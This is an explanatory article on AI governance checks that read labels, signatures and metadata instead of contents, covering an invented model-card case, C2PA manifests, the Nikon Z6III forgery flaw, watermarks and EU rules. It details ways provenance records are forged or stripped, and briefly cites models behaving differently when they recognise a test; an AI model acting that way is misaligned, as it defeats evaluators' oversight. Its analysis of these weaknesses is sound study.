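# Safety checks in AI governance that verify labels and metadata instead of contents

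## What a label check establishes and what it leaves open

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards and voluntary practices that governments, companies and researchers use to try to control how people build, sell and use AI. Every rule needs some way to check whether people follow it. A publisher may have to label computer-generated pictures, a developer may have to disclose how a model scored on a safety test, and an exporter of AI chips has to state where the chips are going. Very often, the official, customer or computer program doing the check reads only the label or statement, without inspecting the shipment or testing the model.

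A *declaration* is a statement about a thing that comes, directly or through others, from the party being checked, such as a licence tag on a dataset, a test score in a company's report, or a line on a customs form. In a *label check*, the checker reads a declaration and confirms that it is present, well formed and perhaps signed, without examining what it describes. In a *content check*, the checker examines the thing itself or works out the declared fact again from evidence. A food inspector who reads "no nuts" on a jar and ticks a box has done a label check, while sending the jar to a laboratory would be a content check. Many labels in AI governance are *metadata*, which is data attached to a file or object that describes it.

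### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Most modern labels for digital things rely on the same few cryptographic tools. A hash function computes a short number of fixed length, the *hash*, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 256 bits whether the input is a one-line email or a feature film. In the US government's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, Dang (2012) describes the purpose of hashes as detecting whether a message has changed since its hash was computed. Any change to the message will, with very high probability, give a different hash, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the standard, considers it computationally infeasible to find two messages with the same hash.

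A hash can serve as a *binding*, a technical link between a label and one particular file. If the label contains the file's hash, moving the label to another file creates a detectable mismatch. But a forger who controls both the file and the label can alter the file, compute its new hash and write that into the label.

A *digital signature* closes this gap. The signer holds two matching keys, which are long numbers: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. In the usual procedure, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) lays down, signing and checking go like this:

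1. The signer computes the hash of the document.
2. The signer's software combines the hash with the private key. The result is the signature.
3. The signer sends out the document and the signature together.
4. The recipient computes the hash of the document again and runs a mathematical test on the hash, the signature and the public key. The test succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and the document is still the same.

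Anyone can carry out the last step, but only a holder of the private key can carry out the second. A thief who copies the key can sign as well as its owner, so the arrangement depends on keeping the key secret.

A key is only a number, so it doesn't show who owns it. As NIST points out, anyone with a valid pair of keys could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A *certificate* links a key to its owner. A certification authority, an organisation that both sides trust, checks the key owner's proof of identity, then signs a small file containing the owner's name and public key. The certificate is therefore also a signed statement, about who owns the key, and it is only as reliable as the authority's identity check.

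### A false sentence that passes every check

In an invented example, a company called Fernhill sells a language model called Wren. Fernhill publishes a model card, a short document describing the model, containing the sentence "This model was trained only on licensed text." In fact, a Fernhill engineer put 40,000 pirated novels into the training text. Fernhill's software computes a hash for each of Wren's files, lists the hashes beside the sentence, and signs the sentence and list together with the company's private key, for which Fernhill holds a valid certificate.

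A hospital downloads Wren. The hospital's software confirms that a recognised authority issued the certificate to Fernhill and that the signature is valid. It then hashes every downloaded file and compares the hashes with the signed list. They all match, so the screen shows a green tick, even though the statement beside it is false.

Nothing has malfunctioned. If an intruder had swapped Wren's files on the download site, the hashes would not have matched and the hospital would have known. The check would also have failed if an honest employee had corrected the card on the same site to mention the novels, because the software detects any change to the signed text, even a correction.

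The example follows a scheme that companies already use in part. The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group that includes staff from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends that developers sign claims about their models. Some claims concern a model's hash, and others concern the process and inputs that produced it. A third kind is open-ended and has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue.

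The hospital has learned only that Fernhill stated P. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that users can "be assured" of a test score above some threshold if the signed claim contains it, but this is true only for users who already trust the signer. Elsewhere the group concedes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Its remedy for a false claim is that users trust the signer less afterwards, but someone must first discover the falsehood, and no step in the signature check would reveal it.

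### Four questions to put to any label

The example separates four things that the single word "verified" tends to run together:

1. Has anyone altered the record since its issue?
2. Who issued it?
3. Is it true?
4. Did the issuer leave anything undeclared?

A valid signature with a sound certificate settles the first two and has no bearing on the others.

The fourth question is easy to overlook because a record can be entirely accurate and still fail it. Suppose the pirated novels never existed and Fernhill's sentence is accurate. Fernhill might still have trained a second model, on any data, and told nobody. A checker could confirm every line on Wren's card without discovering that second model.

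Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, build their plan around this distinction. They ask how states could check one another's compliance with a future agreement on large-scale AI, and they require declarations to be both correct and complete. Under their scheme, a party could cheat in four ways. It could make a false declaration, openly declare a violation and hope that nobody notices (for instance, by reporting the release of a model that lacked a required approval), use a declared computing centre for an undeclared purpose, or run an undeclared centre. A careful reader of labels can catch the open violation because the declaration itself contains the evidence, but detecting the other three requires more than reading labels.

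Baker and colleagues add that a rational cheat will take the route least likely to be discovered, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. In an invented example, inspectors catch 95 per cent of false declarations and 10 per cent of undeclared activities. A cheat will then declare nothing, so the system will catch about 10 per cent of cheating, and money spent on raising the 95 per cent to 99 would be wasted.

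Nuclear inspection has faced a similar problem. According to a U.S. Department of Energy timeline (2021), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspection agreements should verify both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare. Completeness is still harder to verify. In 2024, 137 states had accepted both the standard agreement and a further protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities for 75 of them. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still working on possible undeclared material.

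### Ways of reaching the contents

A checker can examine all the contents instead of relying on the label. In Wren's case, that means comparing every document in Fernhill's training text with a file of licences. A program could do much of the matching, but the result would cover only the text that Fernhill handed over.

*Examining a random sample* takes less work. The checker has to choose the documents, because if Fernhill chose them, it would offer clean ones. The method is also far more likely to find common faults than rare ones. Baker and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell a small violation from statistical noise using methods based on sampling and approximation.

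Under both methods, Fernhill could show the checker a spotless dataset that it never used. *Repeating the calculation* addresses this weakness by tying the data to the model. If Fernhill declares that a certain program, run on certain data, produced Wren, a checker with enough computers can rerun part of the training and compare the results with Fernhill's. This method is not yet dependable against a determined cheat, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an open research problem.

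A developer can also embed a watermark, a hidden signal in the pixels, sound or words that a detector can find even after someone has stripped the file's metadata. Watermarks are better suited to marking what Wren writes than the data it was trained on, and they contain only the information their maker chose to include.

Lastly, a trusted hardware chip can record which software it is running and sign the record, a procedure known as attestation. The hospital would then rely on the chip's manufacturer, and on the chip being hard to tamper with, instead of on Fernhill.

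These methods help with undeclared activity only where the checker already knows where to look, and people may be more useful than instruments for finding it. The engineer who added the novels knows something that the checker can't learn from any Fernhill file. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work among their six layers of verification. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because the outcome depends heavily on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, lists whistleblower protections alongside audits, software and hardware as a route to verification, and says that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

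### What a content check costs

The costs are of five kinds: money, computation, access, loss of secrecy and wrong results.

Verification requires money for inspectors, instruments and new equipment, and nobody knows how much some methods would cost. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for building verification features into AI hardware that are good enough for use between rival states. They range from an optimistic tens of millions of dollars and two years to total impossibility. Repeating a developer's training run to check it also occupies machines that could be doing other work.

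The checker needs access to the files, the building or the staff, and the party being checked may refuse. But Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspection, others can presume a violation when a party refuses.

The party being checked often minds the loss of secrecy most. Anyone who has read Fernhill's training text in full has also seen how Fernhill builds its models, and the trained model is a set of files that a visitor could copy. Between states, even the location or size of a computing centre may reveal something of military value. Some newer chips partly address this through confidential computing, in which the two sides feed in encrypted material, a program that both have inspected runs on it, and only the result comes out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this would be secure against every state.

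A check can wrongly flag an honest party or miss a violation. Even a checker with full access to the real AI model can get the wrong result. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an opinion essay, Tsinghua University scholar Dong (2026) notes that models change rapidly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, and concludes that a one-off certificate is not enough.

### Why institutions read labels anyway

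By comparison, a label check is fast and needs no inspector. A computer can verify a signature in a fraction of a second and do the same for every file that enters an organisation. The checker sees only a sentence and some hashes, so the check reveals no trade secrets. It also protects against tampering by outsiders. If a website that redistributes Wren supplies an altered copy, the hospital's software will detect the change.

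A label can also carry forward the result of an earlier content check. Nuclear inspectors who have measured what is in a container can seal it, and on the next visit they need only check the seal. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports IAEA figures showing that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals. The agency exists to examine contents, but it checked about 24 seals for every sample it took.

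The other great advantage of a signed statement is legal, because the signer can't easily disown it. NIST calls this non-repudiation, meaning that the recipient can show a third party, such as a court, that the claimed signer signed it. Once a statement is on record, the law can punish a false one, as California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report on each new one, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks the rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can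 pursue. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit against OpenAI on 15 November 2026, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

How well a penalty deters false statements depends on how often they are discovered. If one in twenty were discovered, and each of those drew the full $1 million fine, a developer would pay an average of $50,000 per false statement. Raising the fine would help, and so would raising the rate of discovery, which requires someone to check the contents. The California statute leaves such a check possible, because a developer that redacts trade secrets and security details from what it publishes must keep the unredacted information for five years.

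## Signed image records: C2PA and the Nikon Z6III

A photograph can carry the same kind of signed statement as Fernhill's model card. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record of origin and edits to pictures, video and sound. The record is called a *manifest*, though the public usually sees it under the name Content Credentials. Leica, Nikon and Sony have built the standard into cameras, and Photoshop can attach a manifest to the pictures it exports.

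### Making and checking a manifest

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge with a camera that supports the standard. The camera's software then goes through these steps:

1. It writes a set of *assertions*. Implementation guidance from C2PA defines an assertion as labelled data representing a statement about the file by whoever created or processed it. Here the assertions might give the camera model, the time and the fact that this is a new photograph.
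2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it to the assertions, which binds the record to this one picture.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a short document, the *claim*, and signs the claim with the camera's private key.
4. It attaches the certificate for that key. It can also ask an outside timestamp service for a signed note of the time at which the signature existed.
5. It stores the whole package in the picture file as the manifest.

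The newspaper's picture desk opens the file in a *validator*, a program that checks manifests. The validator checks the hashes and the signature, as the hospital's software did with Wren. Then it checks whether the authority that issued the certificate is on a *trust list* of approved authorities. If the authority isn't listed, the signature may still be mathematically sound, but the validator shows a warning that the issuer is unrecognised. The timestamp helps show that the camera signed while its certificate was valid.

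C2PA added the trust list to its standard in January 2024. According to a C2PA white paper (2025), the list remained internal and unofficial until the coalition's *conformance programme*, which certifies products, took it over. The programme opened in June 2025, according to Kaye and Dixon's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*.

If every test succeeds, the picture desk knows that nobody has altered the protected parts of the file since it was signed and that the signer held a key certified by a listed authority, but it still doesn't know whether the bridge flooded. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) stress that a valid signature does not certify "the semantic truth of the assertions".

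A failed check or a missing manifest doesn't prove forgery. Converting a picture to another format or recompressing it breaks the hash, even if the picture looks the same. The standard therefore also allows *soft bindings*, which use a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance. These survive compression, but an attacker may be able to make a different picture with a matching fingerprint. Kaye and Dixon warn that missing C2PA metadata can count against a file, so an authentic picture that has lost its manifest may look suspect.

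A manifest from a camera is meant to be more reliable than one from a person. A photographer can type anything into a caption, but the manufacturer can design the camera to sign only what its own sensor has captured. As long as that design works, the signature is good evidence that light from somewhere fell on the sensor. Nikon's design failed after eight days.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update for the Z6III, a mirrorless camera, that included its first C2PA feature, the Nikon Authenticity Service. In its launch announcement, Nikon said the service was mainly for media organisations and creators who need "a high level of trustworthiness in their work". The feature was still officially a test version.

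Adam Horshack, a photographer, found that the Nikon Z6III could build a new picture using image data its sensor hadn't captured, and would sign the result as its own. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) first described the flaw, after Horshack had obtained a valid signature for an image from a second Z6III that had no signing certificate. Within weeks, his camera had also signed an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* notes that the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated image, not a photograph of a screen.

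The record was false, like the sentence on Fernhill's model card, even though the cryptography worked throughout. The key and certificate were genuine, and the hash matched the image of the pug.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Neither step was enough to stop the forgeries. The suspension prevented photographers from installing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing images until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Revoking a certificate, or cancelling it before it expires, works only if validators check for revocation. C2PA's software kit contains code for this check, but the available tools didn't run it by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his forgeries failed validation. He told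 PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the maintainers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make the check standard.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested one of Horshack's AI images more than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another certified validator, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025, although PetaPixel had reported it in September.

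Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. On 25 August 2026, almost exactly a year after the launch, the service was still disabled, according to *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), a post on the enthusiasts' site Nikon Rumors.

### Testing the standard itself

Nikon's flaw was in one camera model, but the validators' failure to notice the revocation stemmed from the standard. Golaszewski and colleagues, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency, examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance programme. Their work included a formal analysis, in which researchers model a protocol mathematically and search for ways an attacker could make honest participants disagree.

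The researchers tested C2PA against five security goals. The specification claims only two of them, and the researchers added three that they consider essential for any system of this kind.

| Goal | What it requires | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the manifest | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the file, except in parts that the signer has excluded | C2PA |
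| Timestamp agreement | The signing device and the validator agree on the time | The researchers |
| Validator consistency | Validators using the same version and trust lists reach the same result | The researchers |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect a change to any part of the file | The researchers |

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets none of the five. This conclusion rests heavily on revocation. If a validator doesn't check whether a certificate has been revoked, a stolen key keeps working, and no other protection helps. The specification makes this check optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is for the validator to contact a server about a particular certificate, and the server's operator can learn from this whose pictures someone is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues want validators to download a full list of revoked certificates instead,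 which would reveal much less, but the specification forbids this.

An attacker without a compromised key can do less, but can still falsify some metadata. The specification lets a signer leave some bytes out of the hash, partly so that a photographer can remove a location later, and changing those bytes doesn't invalidate the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores GPS coordinates in these unprotected bytes. The researchers changed the location in a Pixel picture, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning.

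Dates could also be altered. The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Someone can therefore replace the timestamp, and validators will show the new date without a warning that it may not be the original. The team suggests including evidence of the time in the data that the device signs.

Signed records can also fail validation without being attacked. One picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

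C2PA's conformance programme may miss such problems because it certifies products largely on what companies report about them. Nobody examines how a product functions or reads its source code, and the programme sets no security requirements for validators. A validator's certificate is therefore itself the result of a label check, which helps to explain how two certified validators could give opposite answers about the same picture of a pug.

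Golaszewski and colleagues report that Google and C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the specification, dated 5 January (C2PA, 2026). C2PA addressed none of the remaining suggestions in version 2.4, from April, and does not appear to have replied publicly to the analysis. The researchers call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for legal evidence, financial disclosures or journalism, the use for which Nikon had advertised its service.

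### Leaving out the AI

Even a repaired C2PA would accept a valid but incomplete record. The specification doesn't require signers to declare that a picture came from an AI model. Someone can open an AI-generated picture in Photoshop, adjust it slightly and export it with a valid manifest that accurately records a human edit but omits the picture's origin.

To create this situation deliberately, Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion XL and embedded an invisible watermark in each using Meta's Pixel Seal. They then signed the pictures with one of two manifests. The accurate manifest recorded that Stable Diffusion XL had created the picture and included a field marking it as the output of a trained algorithm. The misleading one recorded an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left the field out. The paper describes the difference as the omission of a single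 field, but the misleading manifest also named a different action and program.

Every signature was valid. The team then submitted one of the pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public validator. The site labeled the picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but as edited by a human, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. The watermark was in the pixels both times, but the site can't check for it.

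As a remedy, the researchers propose reading the manifest and the watermark together. Pixel Seal hides 256 bits in a picture. A picture without the watermark matches about half the expected bits by chance, so the researchers counted the watermark as present if more than 75 per cent matched. Their program raises an alarm when a picture has an AI watermark but its valid manifest doesn't disclose the use of AI.

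The researchers tested this on seven sets of 500 pictures. One set had neither watermark nor manifest, one had only the watermark, one had the honest manifest, and one had the misleading manifest. For the other three sets, they compressed the pictures, cropped them or simulated a screenshot before attaching the misleading manifest. The program classified all 3,500 pictures correctly. About 90 per cent of the bits survived in the worst case among the altered pictures.

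The perfect score is less surprising because the program only looks up two readings in a small table, so it is right whenever both readings are right. The researchers had also embedded the watermark themselves and knew which bits to expect. They used a single watermarking method, chosen for its robustness. A weaker watermark might not survive cropping, which would leave the misleading manifest as the only evidence. The researchers signed with certificates they had made themselves, so the public validator warned that the issuer was unrecognised, but a forger with a commercial certificate would avoid that warning.

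The tests also left out genuine photographs with valid manifests, the pictures a newspaper cares about most, so the rate of false alarms on them is unknown. That rate may matter, because the paper cites earlier work in which attackers removed invisible watermarks or transplanted them. Someone who copied an AI watermark onto an honest photographer's picture of a flood could make the joint check wrongly flag it.

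Still, the joint check is a simple improvement that requires only a validator and a watermark detector, both of which already exist. Nemecek and colleagues attribute the gap to organisation, since different communities built the two systems. In practice, a validator would need access to a detector for each major watermark, such as Google's SynthID. The joint check also doesn't help with pictures from AI models that add no watermark.

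### Signing closer to the sensor

Camera and phone makers have spent 2026 working on the problem at the moment of capture. The software between the sensor and the signature is an obvious target for attack. In August, Buchanan (2026) showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that the Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme, could be made to sign an AI-generated image as an unedited photograph.

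Apple took a different route in September, with a feature for the iPhone 18 Pro called Reference Image. In its technical description, Apple (2026) objects that C2PA-based systems attach their records after capture, so that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can compromise the result without the viewer noticing. Apple moved the first signature into the sensor. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, sets out the process. According to Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, it runs like this:

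1. In the factory, each sensor generates its own key pair and never releases the private key. Apple certifies the public one.
2. When the user turns on the special mode, the sensor signs its raw data before the data leaves the hardware. A security chip in the phone adds a signature covering details such as zoom and exposure.
3. The phone stores the signed bundle as a "digital negative".
4. If the user wants a shareable proof, the phone sends the negative to Apple's servers. They check the signatures, confirm that sensor and phone belong together, process the data into a viewable picture and sign it with Apple's own key.

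The user can edit the ordinary photo freely, and anything erased from it remains visible in the reference image. This design should prevent the method Horshack used, because the sensor would never sign image data from elsewhere.

Apple also handles time more carefully than C2PA does. The phone collects a signed timestamp every 15 minutes on average (Apple's post, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Apple Reference Image*) and requests another after taking a picture. If the last timestamp before the flood photograph is 14:00 and the next is 14:06, the photographer must have taken it between those times.

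None of this prevents someone from photographing a fake, because a sensor records light from a screen as faithfully as light from a real flood. Apple's servers run a private AI model that checks whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor, but Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the model also checks for photographed screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection.

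Sony's cameras sign images in the C2PA format, and Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* advertises a 3D check that can confirm the camera captured a solid subject and not a flat image on a screen. This is the closest measure here to a content check, since it tests a physical property of the scene. It doesn't detect staging, and the service covers only still pictures. Pageau (2026) reported in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* that in December Sony launched Camera Verify, which lets users share the results as web reports.

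These protections cost money and don't work with most existing equipment. Individual photographers need a paid licence for Sony's service, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. Apple's method needs a new sensor, so owners of older iPhones can't get it through a software update. Apple's servers must also do additional processing to produce the reference image.

Revocation also harms honest users. When Nikon cancelled its certificates, it told customers that their signed images, including real photographs as well as the pug image, could no longer serve as proof of provenance. A photographer who had documented a flood in the first week of September 2025, for example, would have lost that proof. Apple has tried to limit this harm by making it possible to revoke a single photo, or all photos from one sensor, without affecting anyone else's.

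The signer's privacy is harder to protect. Masnick, writing in Techdirt, describes a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary maker's C2PA-enabled editing software asks for her name, email address and country during installation. She later wants to give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but the signed record could expose her. Apple avoids this by putting the same company signature on every reference image. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, notes that a viewer can verify a picture without learning which iPhone or photographer produced it. But to revoke everything from one faulty sensor, some part of Apple's system has to connect the pictures that came from it. The documentary maker would be anonymous to her audience but would still have to trust Apple. Developers quoted by InfoQ objected to this dependence on the company's cloud.

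## Labels and watermarks on AI-generated media

Companies that make AI image generators use the same kind of manifest as Nikon, but theirs states that a picture came from an AI model rather than a camera. Few people will open a picture in a validator to check. Most will see it in a social media feed, where they depend on the platform to read the manifest and show a visible label.

### What platforms do with the records

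Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, has twice tested whether platforms label AI-generated media. For its October 2025 audit, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

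Indicator repeated the test in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for news media, dates the second audit to March and has used the results to infer which records each platform reads.

| Platform | Share labelled in 2026 | Records it seems to read |
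|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA manifests, but not Meta's tags |
| Pinterest | 67% | Meta's tags and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's manifests, but not Meta's tags |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's tags |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Meta's tags, but not C2PA manifests |

OpenAI and Google record the use of AI in a C2PA manifest, though they use different versions of the standard. Meta records it in the picture's ordinary metadata, which is unsigned. LinkedIn therefore recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Instagram, which it owns, doesn't appear to read C2PA manifests.

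These were easy cases because Indicator used well-known generators whose makers had promised to tag their output, yet many accurate records never reached the viewer. Both audits took place before the EU's marking rules took effect in August 2026, so the platforms may have improved since.

Few images on news sites carry these records. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count, had covered 6,845 images by 1 July 2026 and found a manifest in 15 of them, or 0.22 per cent. Thirteen of the manifests were valid. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one belonged to an image that had changed after signing, which typically happens when a website recompresses its pictures. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, and no camera maker had signed any. Since news photographs normally lack a manifest, an editor can't treat a missing one as a warning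 sign.

### How an invisible watermark works

A typical watermarking system for pictures works like this:

1. An *encoder*, a program run by the company that owns the generator, takes the picture and a string of hidden bits (ones and zeros). It changes the pixels very slightly, in a pattern that represents those bits.
2. People compress, crop and repost the picture, which damages part of the pattern.
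3. A *detector* reads a string of bits back out of the pixels. It produces a string for any picture, including one that never had a watermark.
4. The detector compares this string with the expected one. If the share of matching bits reaches a set *threshold*, it reports a watermark.

The threshold determines how often the detector wrongly flags an unmarked picture. Nemecek and colleagues used a 256-bit mark and a threshold of 75 per cent when they compared watermarks with manifests. In an unmarked picture, each bit has an even chance of matching, so the average number of matches is 256 × ½ = 128. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, is √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The threshold is 192 matches, which is 64, or eight standard deviations, above the average.

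The chance that an unmarked picture matches at least 192 of the 256 bits is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in four quadrillion. If the detector examined a trillion unmarked pictures, the chance of even one false alarm would be about one in 4,000. Much of this safety comes from the length of the mark. With only 32 bits and the same 75 per cent threshold, an unmarked picture would pass about once in 286 attempts.

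The calculation assumes that the bits are independent and that the detector has no bias towards ones or zeros. A real detector may read similar bits from every picture of a clear sky, so its maker has to measure the error rate on real pictures. The calculation also covers only accidental matches. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes transferring a watermark from one picture to another as difficult but possible. A forged mark could match nearly every bit, so a stricter threshold would not help.

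A text watermark works through the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the one the company is adding to its Claude models. A model normally chooses at random between equally good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they match it.

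If every choice were between two equally likely words, unmarked text would fit the key about half the time, and the arithmetic would be the same as for the picture. But a paragraph may contain only a few dozen free choices, and a factual sentence may contain none. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one word is right. Computer code and lightly corrected human writing also leave few free choices. Even a strong result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and can't distinguish an essay Claude wrote from one it heavily edited.

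Anthropic's method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID is Google's family of watermarks for text, pictures and sound. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in this work. Companies can use the same technique with different keys, and Anthropic's key can't be used to tell whether another company's model wrote a text, even if that model also has a watermark.

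### Why a missing watermark proves nothing

OpenAI took most of these steps in 2026. It had been attaching C2PA manifests to its images since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it added SynthID watermarks to images on 19 May 2026 and opened a public checking tool at the same time. It extended the watermark to audio on 31 July, and on 5 October it announced an extension to text in the EU to comply with EU law.

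Anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF to OpenAI's tool, which looks for the company's manifests and watermarks. A positive result indicates that an OpenAI product generated or exported the file. OpenAI explains on its help page that the result doesn't identify who made the file or confirm that the content is accurate or unedited.

When the tool finds nothing, the result is inconclusive. The file may come from another company's generator, from a time before OpenAI added marks, or from a product that doesn't add them. A website may have removed the manifest, and compression or editing may have made the watermark undetectable. An audio clip may be too short. Researchers have also removed invisible watermarks from images and audio with little loss of quality.

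In a hypothetical example, a newspaper receives 1,000 pictures of a flood, 100 of them AI-generated. A tool that checks for AI marks finds one in 40 of the 100. Of the 960 pictures with no mark, 60 are still AI-generated. The absence of a mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 10 per cent to about 6, which is not nearly enough for the editor to print it as genuine.

### The European code

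Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required *providers*, the companies that offer generative AI systems, to mark their systems' output so that a machine can detect it, as far as is technically feasible. Systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December to comply. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

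The Act doesn't specify which marks to use. Independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office address this in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), whose final text came out on 10 June. They concluded that no single technique is good enough for most content that can spread online, so they ask for both signed metadata, for which C2PA is the obvious candidate, and an invisible watermark.

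| Content | Marks required |
|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text inside files such as PDFs | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Plain text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) | A watermark |
| Very short plain text | None |
| Output that can't leave a closed physical product, mainly used for instructions | One mark of either kind |

A provider may use a different technique, or only one, if it can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good.

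Companies must obey Article 50 whether or not they sign the voluntary code. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had counted 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, ByteDance, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that haven't signed must convince the authorities that their own methods are sufficient.

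In practice, the evidence of compliance will often be another declaration. No recognised benchmark for watermarks exists yet, so signatories test their own systems by their own measures and write up the results, with or without outside experts. The code also allows a content check, because national authorities can request access to the marking and detection systems as well as the paperwork. An official could then generate a thousand pictures, compress and crop them, and count how many still carry a detectable mark.

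The code does little about the failures Indicator found. Signatories must try to preserve existing metadata when their AI systems transform a file, but those that run social media platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve it there.

Young and colleagues describe the timetable for the California AI Transparency Act as of January 2026, when legislators were still amending it. From August 2026, providers of generative AI must put a hidden disclosure in their output, offer users a visible one, and supply a public detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance records that follow widely adopted standards, preserve them where feasible, and show them to users. Requirements for camera makers begin in 2028.

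If platforms comply, far fewer records should disappear between the generator and the viewer. But Young and colleagues warn that "widely adopted" standards include ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit. A platform could satisfy the law by displaying a false date under an old photograph. They also object to the law's requirement that disclosures be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", because current techniques can't make removal that hard for a skilled opponent.

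### When real pictures look fake

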